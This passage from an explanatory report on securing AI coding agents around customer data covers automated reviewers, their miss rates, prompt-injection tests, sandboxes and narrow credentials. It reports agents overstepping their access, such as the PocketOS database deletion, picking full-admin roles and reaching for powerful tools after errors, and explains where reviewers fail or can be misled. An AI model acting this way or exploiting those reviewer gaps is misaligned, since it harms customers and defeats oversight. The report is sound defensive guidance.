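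Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they saw. Reading private data was never part of the assigned task, yet only 10 people chose "never" for it. A company that sets its customer database to "ask" may similarly think it has restricted access, when it has only postponed the decision until someone sees a prompt and likely approves it.

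In one of Yan's groups, an automated reviewer also checked requests, but it referred every unwanted action to the person. The study therefore doesn't test a reviewer that blocks actions by itself.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic described auto mode's reviewer in March 2026. Claude Code first checks whether a tool call is exempt from review. Tools that only read or search files are exempt, as are actions that match a narrow allow rule the user has written. Edits to files inside the project are also exempt, because developers can usually see and reverse them through version control. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules for Python and similar interpreters, since these would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

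Because of these exemptions, an agent can overwrite a file of exported customer orders in the project folder without triggering a review. Version control can restore the old contents only if someone had already committed them.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The reviewer starts with a fast check, in which a model instructed to lean towards blocking answers in one word whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reasons through the same material before making a final decision. Most actions pass the fast check, so the slower one adds little overhead.

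In both checks, the model applies more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, switching off logs and searching for usable credentials. A few exceptions permit routine actions that would otherwise match a rule. The model must then decide whether the user authorised the particular action, not just whether it would help with the user's goal. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

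The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could give a persuasive but mistaken reason for a dangerous action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker's planted instructions would appear there. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem intended to redirect the agent.

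Anthropic acknowledges that removing this material has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. The same limit could matter with customer data, because the reviewer receives a database command but not the rows that an earlier query returned. If a live table has a vague name such as "tmp_orders", the reviewer may be unable to determine that it contains real customers' orders. By August, Anthropic had begun to give the reviewer some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

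When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code returns the reason to the agent and tells it to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the design Anthropic described in March, an unattended run would end at that point. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Companies can add their own rules to this category, such as one against exporting customer tables.

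Codex's reviewer handles only requests that already need approval. According to OpenAI, the reviewer's policy denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows. Anthropic measured both in March 2026.

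| What Anthropic measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode practical by reducing the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 of the 10,000 to about 40. But it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught, which raises the share of missed overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. A company that cared more about protecting its data than avoiding delays might prefer to use only the stricter, fast check for agents that work near customer records.

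The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository.

Auto mode treats the user's words as authorisation, so it offers much less protection when an employee asks for something the company would not permit. *Ajar* (2026), which tests several defences for agents, describes an early trial in which the researchers put the instruction for each tool call in the user's own message, and auto mode allowed every call. *Ajar* also notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so outsiders can test the reviewer only inside the product. OpenAI has published both the code and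 the default policy of its reviewer.

Error rates vary widely with the kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in the spring on 128 requests that left the target, reach or risk of an action unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because over a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the reviewer never receives. Among the 160 actions it did assess, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

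Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Ordinary work includes both clear and unclear requests, so neither rate will hold for every company. The risk is probably greatest when a user gives a vague instruction about something important, such as "clear out the old accounts". Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the spring, and its rates could be better now.

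Auto mode also seems to miss much of the harm hidden inside programs that users ask agents to run. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 682 programming tasks in which a careless approach would cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% under auto mode. In another 102 tasks, the damage was hidden inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run, and the rates were 71.6% and 62.7%. In one of these, the user asked for a database migration, a routine change to how a database is organised, but the migration program also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request.

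Claude Code customers should not expect these rates, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer, and their runs without approval used different software. They were also promoting their own tool, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace before deciding whether to keep the result. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, harm in the 102 hidden cases fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

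The improvement makes sense, since a reviewer can judge a command better with information about what the command does. But Caper can reverse only changes made inside the copy. If a command deletes rows on a remote database server, the rows are gone before Caper makes its decision, which is why Wu and colleagues cut off the network during their tests. A company could use this approach to test a database change on a copy of the data, but not on the live database.

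### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in ordinary use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

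Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic examined only flagged sessions, so these figures do not measure how often serious harm occurs across all sessions.

The comparison also can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have involved production systems more often and had more opportunity for serious damage. The safety systems might also flag different kinds of session in each mode, and a model did the grading. Still, the result suggests that manual approval lets through a good deal of serious harm in real work as well as in an experiment.

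### Prompt injection

Anthropic also tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the ones it missed, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

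Anthropic then commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | With an automated reviewer | In bypass mode or full access |
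| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code with three recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The 0% is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even in bypass mode. Most of the protection in this test must have come from the models themselves. In Codex, the success rate was more than two thirds lower with the reviewer on than with full access, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference.

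The absence of successful attacks in 720 attempts doesn't prove that the risk is zero, particularly when the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude. But it used its own browser connection and left out the protections built into each company's browser products. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results appeared, which could change the comparison.

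OpenAI's own figures date from April, three months before the test, so they don't settle the matter. Trębacz and colleagues reported that Codex's reviewer refused 99.3% of invented prompt-injection cases and 90.3% of invented overeager actions. Those figures count refusals of requests that reached the reviewer, whereas Trajectory Labs counted attacks that achieved their aim by any route, so both sets of results could be accurate. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledged that testers had found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Auto-review* warns that the feature is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

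Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher who specialises in prompt injection, claimed that one of his attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). An expert built this attack for the purpose, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will meet a successful one. The result does show why a 0% attack success rate in a fixed set of tests is not enough to rely on, because a real attacker can keep trying new methods until one works.

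### When a person should still review the action

The evidence gives companies fairly good reason to replace routine approval prompts with an automated reviewer. Anthropic's studies of its own product are favourable, but the reviewer performed much worse in independent tests on ambiguous requests and hidden damage. Still, none of these results suggests that a person tired from approving dozens of prompts would do better.

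The same evidence does little to support using bypass mode on customer data. Tasks can also run for hours unattended with an automated reviewer, and OpenAI's reviewer refused only seven of 720 requests. A company that turns off the reviewer as well as the prompts therefore avoids very little waiting and loses a check that catches many dangerous actions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using the reviewer together with a mandatory sandbox and limits on network access.

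Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its automated reviewer did far better than people in its own experiment. The two are consistent because the experiment measured hurried approval of one command among many. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It has not published data on how much such a person catches, so this part of its advice is based on judgement.

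Changes to customers' data, for example, deserve this attention because one missed action can affect thousands of people. If an agent performs 300 actions in an afternoon and only one alters the live customer database, a company can have an engineer examine that one and leave the other 299 to the automated reviewer. The engineer should be able to see which rows the command will change and whether a recent backup exists, since the text of the command may not show either. An agent that reaches this step overnight should wait until the engineer is back at work.

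## What sandboxes and network limits protect

People and automated reviewers both approve some actions they should refuse. A sandbox limits the files, processes and connections available to every command inside it, so its protection doesn't depend on anyone judging an action correctly. Anthropic explains in its documentation that a permission mode determines whether a command runs, while isolation restricts what the command can reach once it runs. A sandboxed agent in bypass mode can attempt anything, but it still can't open a file outside the sandbox.

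### How a sandbox enforces its limits

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, when a developer turns on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the operating system lets scripts the agent runs write only to the project folder and any other folders someone has added. Any program a script starts inherits the same limits, so the agent can't escape them by having one program launch another.

Network connections pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy compares each requested address with a list of approved ones. If the address isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the connection, or blocks it if administrators have chosen that setting.

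Anthropic warns that file limits and network limits work only together. Without network limits, an agent following an attacker's instructions could send out any file it can read. Without file limits, it could tamper with the computer's settings to regain network access.

A virtual machine separates the agent further by giving it, in effect, a second computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this setup in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Code the agent runs there can't see other programs on the user's computer, or any files outside the folders the product shares with it.

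Claude Code's built-in sandbox is weaker, and two of its gaps matter for customer data. First, by default, commands inside it can read almost the whole computer, though they can write only to the project folder. They can read a customer list in the downloads folder unless someone blocks that folder. Second, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Connectors, the programs that link an agent to services such as databases, run outside it, so an agent might query customer records through a connector even if no shell command can reach the database. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't enough by itself for unattended runs. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts its connectors as well.

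### Why a boundary can succeed where approval fails

In February 2026, during a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting instructions into Claude Code. The instructions looked like an ordinary task but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that a reviewer had nothing unusual to catch, since the request came from the user. It concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, such as a network rule that blocks the upload or a file limit that keeps Claude from reading the credentials.

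Christodorescu and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. If a check correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can keep trying until they find one of the 1% it allows, but repeated attempts won't get through to a blocked address. Sandboxes have also failed, including with the agent makers' own models, so this advantage lasts only as long as the sandbox works.

Sandboxing also means fewer approval prompts. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal use. The company didn't measure whether its staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

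### Four places to put customer data

A container protects the computer it runs on. It doesn't protect customer data stored in the container, or on a server that the agent can reach with a password stored in the container. If a company asks an agent in bypass mode to find duplicate customer accounts, what the agent can destroy or disclose depends on where the accounts are stored and which network addresses the agent can reach.

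| Customer data | Network | What the agent can destroy | What can leave |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A copy inside the container | Open | The copy | The whole copy, to any address |
| A copy inside the container | Restricted | The copy | Anything that approved destinations accept |
| On an outside server, with its password in the container | Open | Anything the password allows | Anything the password can read, to any address |
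| On an outside server, with its password in the container | Restricted | Nothing if the server is blocked, otherwise anything the password allows | Nothing from the server if it is blocked, otherwise anything that approved destinations accept |

If the agent has a copy of the accounts and an open network, the main danger is disclosure. Deleting the copy does little harm, since the live database is elsewhere, but the agent can upload every account to a public website. Deletion is also a danger if the agent works in a real folder shared with the computer outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify a project folder shared with write access. In Claude Cowork, a user can make a folder read-only or allow changes without deletion. With the second setting, the agent could presumably still replace a customer list with an empty one.

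Restricting the network gives the agent fewer places to send the copy but doesn't make the copy harder to delete. The model usually runs on its provider's computers, so the text of every file the agent reads still goes there, even with a sandbox. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that writes software security guidance, advises developers to exclude sensitive files from what a coding tool sends and recommends self-hosted tools for regulated or highly sensitive code. Before an agent opens any customer records, a company that uses an outside provider needs to settle whether that provider may process them.

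A container does almost nothing to protect the accounts when they are on an outside server and the network is open. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way. Running the agent in a container would have helped only if the token had been kept outside it.

On a restricted network, the password is useless from inside the container unless the database server is an approved destination. But an agent that has to compare live accounts needs that server, and once someone approves it, the agent can delete whatever the password allows. The approved list controls which servers a command can reach, but not whether the command reads a row or deletes it, so preventing the deletion then depends on the database account's rights.

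Some products keep credentials outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token and attaches it to requests after checking, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the branch set for the session. An agent can't copy a token that never enters its sandbox, although it can still misuse whatever the proxy permits.

### Willison's warning and Meta's rule

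A company can't always keep customer data away from an agent, so it also needs to know which other abilities make that data easy to steal. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data

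Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", bases the warning on how language models treat text. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence, and can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. If an agent has all three abilities, an attacker can plant an instruction to fetch private data and send it out. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. Willison considers filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks inadequate. He argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove, since an agent can remain useful without it.

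Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something that lasts, such as a database row or a booking, so Meta's rule covers attackers who want to destroy data as well as those who want to steal it. The rule is more permissive than Willison's advice to avoid the full combination, because Meta accepts an agent with all three properties if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. Relying on approval is safe only if the person reviews each action carefully, and Meta mentions the risk that a user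 will confirm a warning without reading it.

### An agent that answers support tickets

Suppose an agent reads customers' support tickets, looks up their accounts in a database and emails a reply. This agent reads text that anyone can write, has access to private data and can send information outside the company. An attacker could submit a ticket with hidden instructions to look up other customers and include their details in the reply.

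A support desk can't realistically remove untrusted content, because its job is to read messages from strangers. In Meta's example of an email assistant, by contrast, the user can limit it to messages from trusted senders. The company could show the support agent only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket. This would be much better than exposing every customer's data, but the agent would still have access to private data.

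Restricting what the agent can send is more practical. The agent could run in a container that can reach only the database and the model's provider, and draft replies for an employee to send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses a similar agent and warns that even when someone approves the final message, the agent has still read sensitive records and data can still leave in other ways. Displaying a draft can itself leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in which messages to a user's own inbox could leak data when the user opened them, because they loaded images from outside websites. Showing drafts as plain text, without images or active links, would avoid that problem.

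Meta also allows an agent to change its abilities during a session. The support agent could read the ticket and search the web for product advice before it has any database access, then permanently lose its outside connections when it gains that access. Any planted instruction would still be in the text the model is working from, so Meta's rule also requires that the agent be unable to change anything at that point. Its database account should therefore be read-only.

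Neither Willison's warning nor Meta's rule prevents accidents like those that destroyed data at PocketOS and Replit. If the company gives another agent full write access to the customer database but lets it read only trusted internal files, the agent passes both tests because it reads no untrusted content. It can still mistake live accounts for duplicates and delete them.

One of Meta's own examples, an internal coding agent, has this combination. It can change production systems with little human intervention, provided the company filters out untrustworthy data. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and says it should supplement least privilege, not replace it. A company that used only this rule to decide who may have full permissions could approve an agent much like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

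Willison found another gap within days of the rule's publication. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected that Meta treats an agent as safe if it takes untrusted inputs and can change things, as long as no private data is involved. An agent that reads public product reviews and removes abusive ones fits this description, but a planted instruction could lead it to remove all the others too.

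By August 2026, Willison was describing accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and said injection worried him more. The accidents in Anthropic's internal log are a reason for companies with customer databases to take accidental damage at least as seriously.

### How OpenAI runs Codex on its own work

In May 2026, OpenAI described how its staff use Codex under several of these limits at once. They must run it in a sandbox. They can choose a read-only mode or one that lets Codex write in its workspace, but they can't choose full access.

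OpenAI's published example of its network settings automatically approves a Microsoft login address and every address ending in openai.com. It blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Codex takes web search results from a store of pages that OpenAI maintains, not from live websites. This makes Codex less likely to read a page an attacker has just prepared, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

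Codex keeps its own login details, and those for its connectors, in the operating system's secure password store. This protects those credentials, but not a database password that a developer has left in a project file. Staff have to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes their Codex activity available in the company's records.

OpenAI also sets rules for individual commands. It lets common harmless ones run outside the sandbox without approval, and it can block dangerous ones or require approval for them. Its examples of allowed commands include viewing proposed code changes and reading logs from the systems that run its software. Reading a log changes nothing, but logs sometimes contain customers' email addresses or order details, so a company that copies this rule should check its logs for such data first.

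OpenAI also records what its agents do. Ordinary security software might show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's logs can add the user's request, each approval decision, the results of tool calls, and the connections that the network rules allowed or blocked. When security software flags something unusual, an AI agent examines these logs and gives its analysis to the security team. The team then decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or caused an incident that needs a response.

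Other companies have to turn this logging on. OpenAI says that Codex doesn't export logs by default and that, even with logging on, it leaves out the text of users' prompts unless someone changes that setting too. The logs also include the sandbox and approval settings at the start of each session, which are missing from Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion.

Detailed logs create a risk because database query results may contain customers' records. OpenAI advises companies to treat tool outputs as sensitive, limit who can read the logs and delete them after a set time. Logs help an investigator find out what happened and who needs to know, but they don't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

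OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful actions these limits stopped, or how often they blocked useful work. It also sells Codex, so it has an interest in presenting the arrangement as safe. Its account is still a useful example because OpenAI has chosen not to give its own staff full access for this work.

### What the limits cost

A list of approved network destinations needs regular maintenance. Docker, which makes software for running containers, offers several preset network policies for its agent sandboxes. Under the "Locked Down" setting, described in Docker's *Policies*, a company must approve every destination itself. The "Balanced" setting saves work by already approving model providers, code-hosting services and the sites where developers download software packages. But Docker warns that approving a broad address such as github.com gives an agent access to anything there, including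 material that strangers have posted.

Data can also leave through approved destinations. Docker says its filter checks the address of a connection but not the contents, and Claude Code's built-in proxy has the same limitation. If GitHub is approved so that an agent can download code, the agent may also be able to upload customer records to someone else's project. Anthropic now advises treating each approved address as permission to use everything the service offers. It learned this from a case in which files could leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork must reach to work. Anthropic responded by checking that requests to the service belong to the user's own session. Approving only the functions an agent needs is safer than approving a whole website but takes more effort to set up.

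A list of trusted web addresses can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. In September 2025, Willison reported that Salesforce, whose software stores companies' sales contacts, still trusted an address whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the address and showed that an agent could leak contact details to it. Salesforce corrected its list and added a control on the links its agents can generate.

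Sandboxes also need upkeep. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarises advice from NVIDIA's security testers, notes that a long-running sandbox accumulates access tokens, downloaded programs and leftover files, so an attacker who gets in may find much more than the current task needs. Dartmouth recommends destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule. Developers then have to set up their tools again or automate the setup.

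Isolation can also hide an agent from the company's security team. Customers who evaluated Claude Cowork found that their monitoring software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Some legitimate work can't run inside a sandbox. Docker's command-line tool, for example, doesn't work in Claude Code's built-in one. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. These defaults keep developers working, but a company that relies on the sandbox to protect customer data should use the settings that stop Claude from retrying commands outside it and make a failed start an error.

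Stricter settings will block more useful work, and OpenAI warns that this can push staff towards tools with less oversight. An analyst whose agent can't reach the customer database might export the records to a laptop and use a personal AI account, where the company has no sandbox and no logs. OpenAI recommends telling people which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. An analyst who can get a suitable database connection approved the same afternoon has less reason to export the records.

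## Narrow credentials and access limited to the task

Once a network allowlist lets an agent reach a live database, the permissions of its database account determine what it can do there. Suppose a company keeps 200,000 customer records and asks an agent to find out why one customer received the same invoice twice. Forty of the records concern her, including her account details, invoices and payments. If the agent signs in with an administrator's password, it can read, change or delete all 200,000.

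An account with narrower permissions would keep the agent out of most customer records. But someone has to set it up, and it may block something the agent turns out to need.

### Five levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide whether to permit each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. A company can narrow access at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether it needs a tool at this step, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits.

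The program around the model gives it a list of tools. If the list includes a tool for reading invoices but none for deleting customers, the model can't request a deletion that way. Leaving out a tool helps much less if the list includes a shell, because the agent can write a script that does the same thing. The list also doesn't limit how the agent uses the tools on it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks that developers use to build agents. The frameworks controlled which tools an agent could see, but by default they didn't check whether each call was authorised, so an agent with an invoice tool could read any customer's invoices.

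An agent may need a tool at one step but not the next. The invoice agent needs the payment log while it looks for the fault, but not while it writes the correction, so the program could withdraw access to the log at that point. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a task. An agent can make only authorised calls and still hold access it no longer needs, which an attacker could use by giving the agent a malicious instruction.

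Arguments are the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a customer number. The program can allow the invoice tool for customer 4172 and refuse it for every other customer. Checking arguments is often the most useful level of control for customer data, since a proper request and an improper one may differ only in the customer number.

A permitted call can still return more data than the agent needs. A customer's invoices might include her home address and card number in every row, when the agent needs only dates, amounts and invoice numbers. The company can remove the unnecessary columns and cap the number of rows. The agent can't leak data it never received, and that data doesn't go to the model's provider either.

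Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. If each one gets a copy of its parent's credentials, a sub-agent that only needs to read an error log can also query the customer database. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that avoids this. The program around the agent limits the permissions available for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the code repository. When the agent delegates work, it requests specific permissions for the sub-agent, which can get only permissions within that limit.

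*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how narrow permissions may combine across several agents in a company. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records and another to email outsiders. Neither can disclose the records alone, but together they can if the first passes them to the second.

### Controls in the database

If an agent bypasses the program it runs in, for instance by running its own script with the database password, the restrictions in that program no longer apply, but limits on the database account still do.

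The agent should have its own account. If it signs in as the engineer who started it, it gets all of the engineer's permissions, and the logs don't show which of the two ran a command. A separate account also lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

A read-only role would stop the invoice agent from deleting orders through the database, but not through the hosting provider, which is the route PocketOS's agent took. The company therefore has to restrict its hosting credentials separately.

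Row filters limit which records the account can read. The server adds a condition to every query, so an agent that asks for all invoices receives only those of customer 4172. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, administrators and the owner of a table bypass its filters by default, so the agent's account must be neither. A program outside the agent's control, such as the complaints system, should set the customer number used by the filter, because an agent that can set it can read every customer's records one at a time.

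Masking hides or replaces sensitive fields. The agent might see only the last four digits of a card number, or a code in place of an email address. If the same address always produces the same code, the agent can still tell that two invoices went to the same person. Masked records may still identify someone, since an unusual purchase combined with a postcode can be enough.

A synthetic copy contains invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The agent can have full write access to it because deleting those records harms nobody. The copy is better for testing a fix than for finding the cause of a fault, which may depend on a detail the invented data lacks. For example, if two real accounts share an email address but no synthetic ones do, the agent may test the invoice program repeatedly without seeing a duplicate invoice.

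GitHub can issue apps tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named code repositories and permissions, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). The paper compares these with an older kind of GitHub token that can give an agent about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository its user can access. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools. Researchers have reported an attack that exploited such excess access, in which text planted in a public repository steered an agent into publishing its user's private repositories. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented it.

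Credential expiry mainly protects against later theft, such as the theft of standing access in the Vercel case. It does little against misuse during the task. A one-hour token with an administrator's rights carries those rights for the full hour, and the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds.

The agent must not have access to backups either, as the PocketOS case showed. A company can keep them under a separate account, and can often also use a storage lock that prevents deletion until a set date. The company should practise restoring from these backups, because an untested one may be incomplete.

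For the invoice complaint, the agent could use a read-only account that shows only customer 4172's records, with card numbers masked and a token that expires after an hour. It could test its correction on synthetic records and leave an engineer to apply it to the live system. Setting this up by hand would probably take longer than resolving the complaint, but a company that handles many complaints could set it up once and have the complaints system fill in the customer number each time.

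### How many records one attempt can affect

A simple calculation shows how credentials and an automated reviewer work together:

Expected records affected per dangerous attempt = (1 − share stopped by review) × (share the credentials permit) × (records within reach)

An agent makes a dangerous attempt when it tries to delete, change or disclose records it should leave alone. The calculation assumes that a successful attempt affects every record within reach, so it tends to overestimate the harm. Suppose the narrow credentials give access to only the customer's 40 records and permit only 20% of dangerous attempts, because most are changes that a read-only account can't make.

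| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected records affected |
| :--- | :--- | ---: |
| Full permissions | 1 × 1 × 200,000 | 200,000 |
| The same credentials with a reviewer | 0.11 × 1 × 200,000 | 22,000 |
| Narrow credentials, no reviewer | 1 × 0.2 × 40 | 8 |
| Narrow credentials with a reviewer | 0.11 × 0.2 × 40 | 0.88 |

In this example, the reviewer stops 89% of attempts, the same share that auto mode's reviewer blocked in Anthropic's experiment. All the other inputs are invented, so the results don't predict a real company's losses, which also depend on how often agents make dangerous attempts.

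The comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The reviewer reduces the expected harm about ninefold, while the narrow credentials reduce it 25,000-fold, mostly by putting 199,960 records out of reach. Even if the credentials permitted every attempt on the remaining 40, the expected harm without a reviewer would be 40 records. Narrow credentials also make the reviewer's quality matter less. If the reviewer missed 70.3% of dangerous actions, as in Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous requests, the expected harm would be about 140,600 records with broad credentials and fewer than six with narrow ones.

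Multiplying the shares assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss attempts that the credentials permit and attempts that they block. This may well be false, because reading the customer's own invoices looks like ordinary work, so both safeguards might let through an attempt to read and misuse them. At worst, the credentials would permit every attempt that the reviewer misses, and the expected number of attempts that get past both safeguards would rise from 0.88 to 4.4.

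Narrow credentials don't protect the data if the agent finds a stray token with broad access. Suppose that in one attempt out of 1,000 the agent finds a forgotten password that opens the whole store. Without a reviewer, this adds an average of 200 records per attempt to the expected harm, 25 times the amount from the narrow credentials. The company therefore has to search the agent's files for old passwords and tokens as well as give it an account with narrower access.

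### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Much of this work would be unnecessary if an agent with broad access reliably used as little of it as possible. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios covering databases, healthcare and six other areas. Each scenario gave the agent a task, six tools and up to five turns. Three of the tools were ordinary and three were more powerful, but any of the six could complete the task, so the agent never needed a powerful one. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection.

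Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. In the database scenarios, the rates ranged from 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that companies can run themselves. Newer models may do better, and every scenario deliberately included a more powerful tool, so these are not the rates to expect in everyday work.

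Errors made agents more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios. It switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful token after an error. A company that tests its agent only when every system is working may therefore miss this behaviour.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to a small Qwen model, its score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at this problem worked better, though another Qwen model still chose a powerful tool too early in 27% of scenarios after such training.

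An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In some runs they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In others they told the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry after an error, or they did both. The combination helped one large Qwen model most.

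| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Finished without a powerful tool |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

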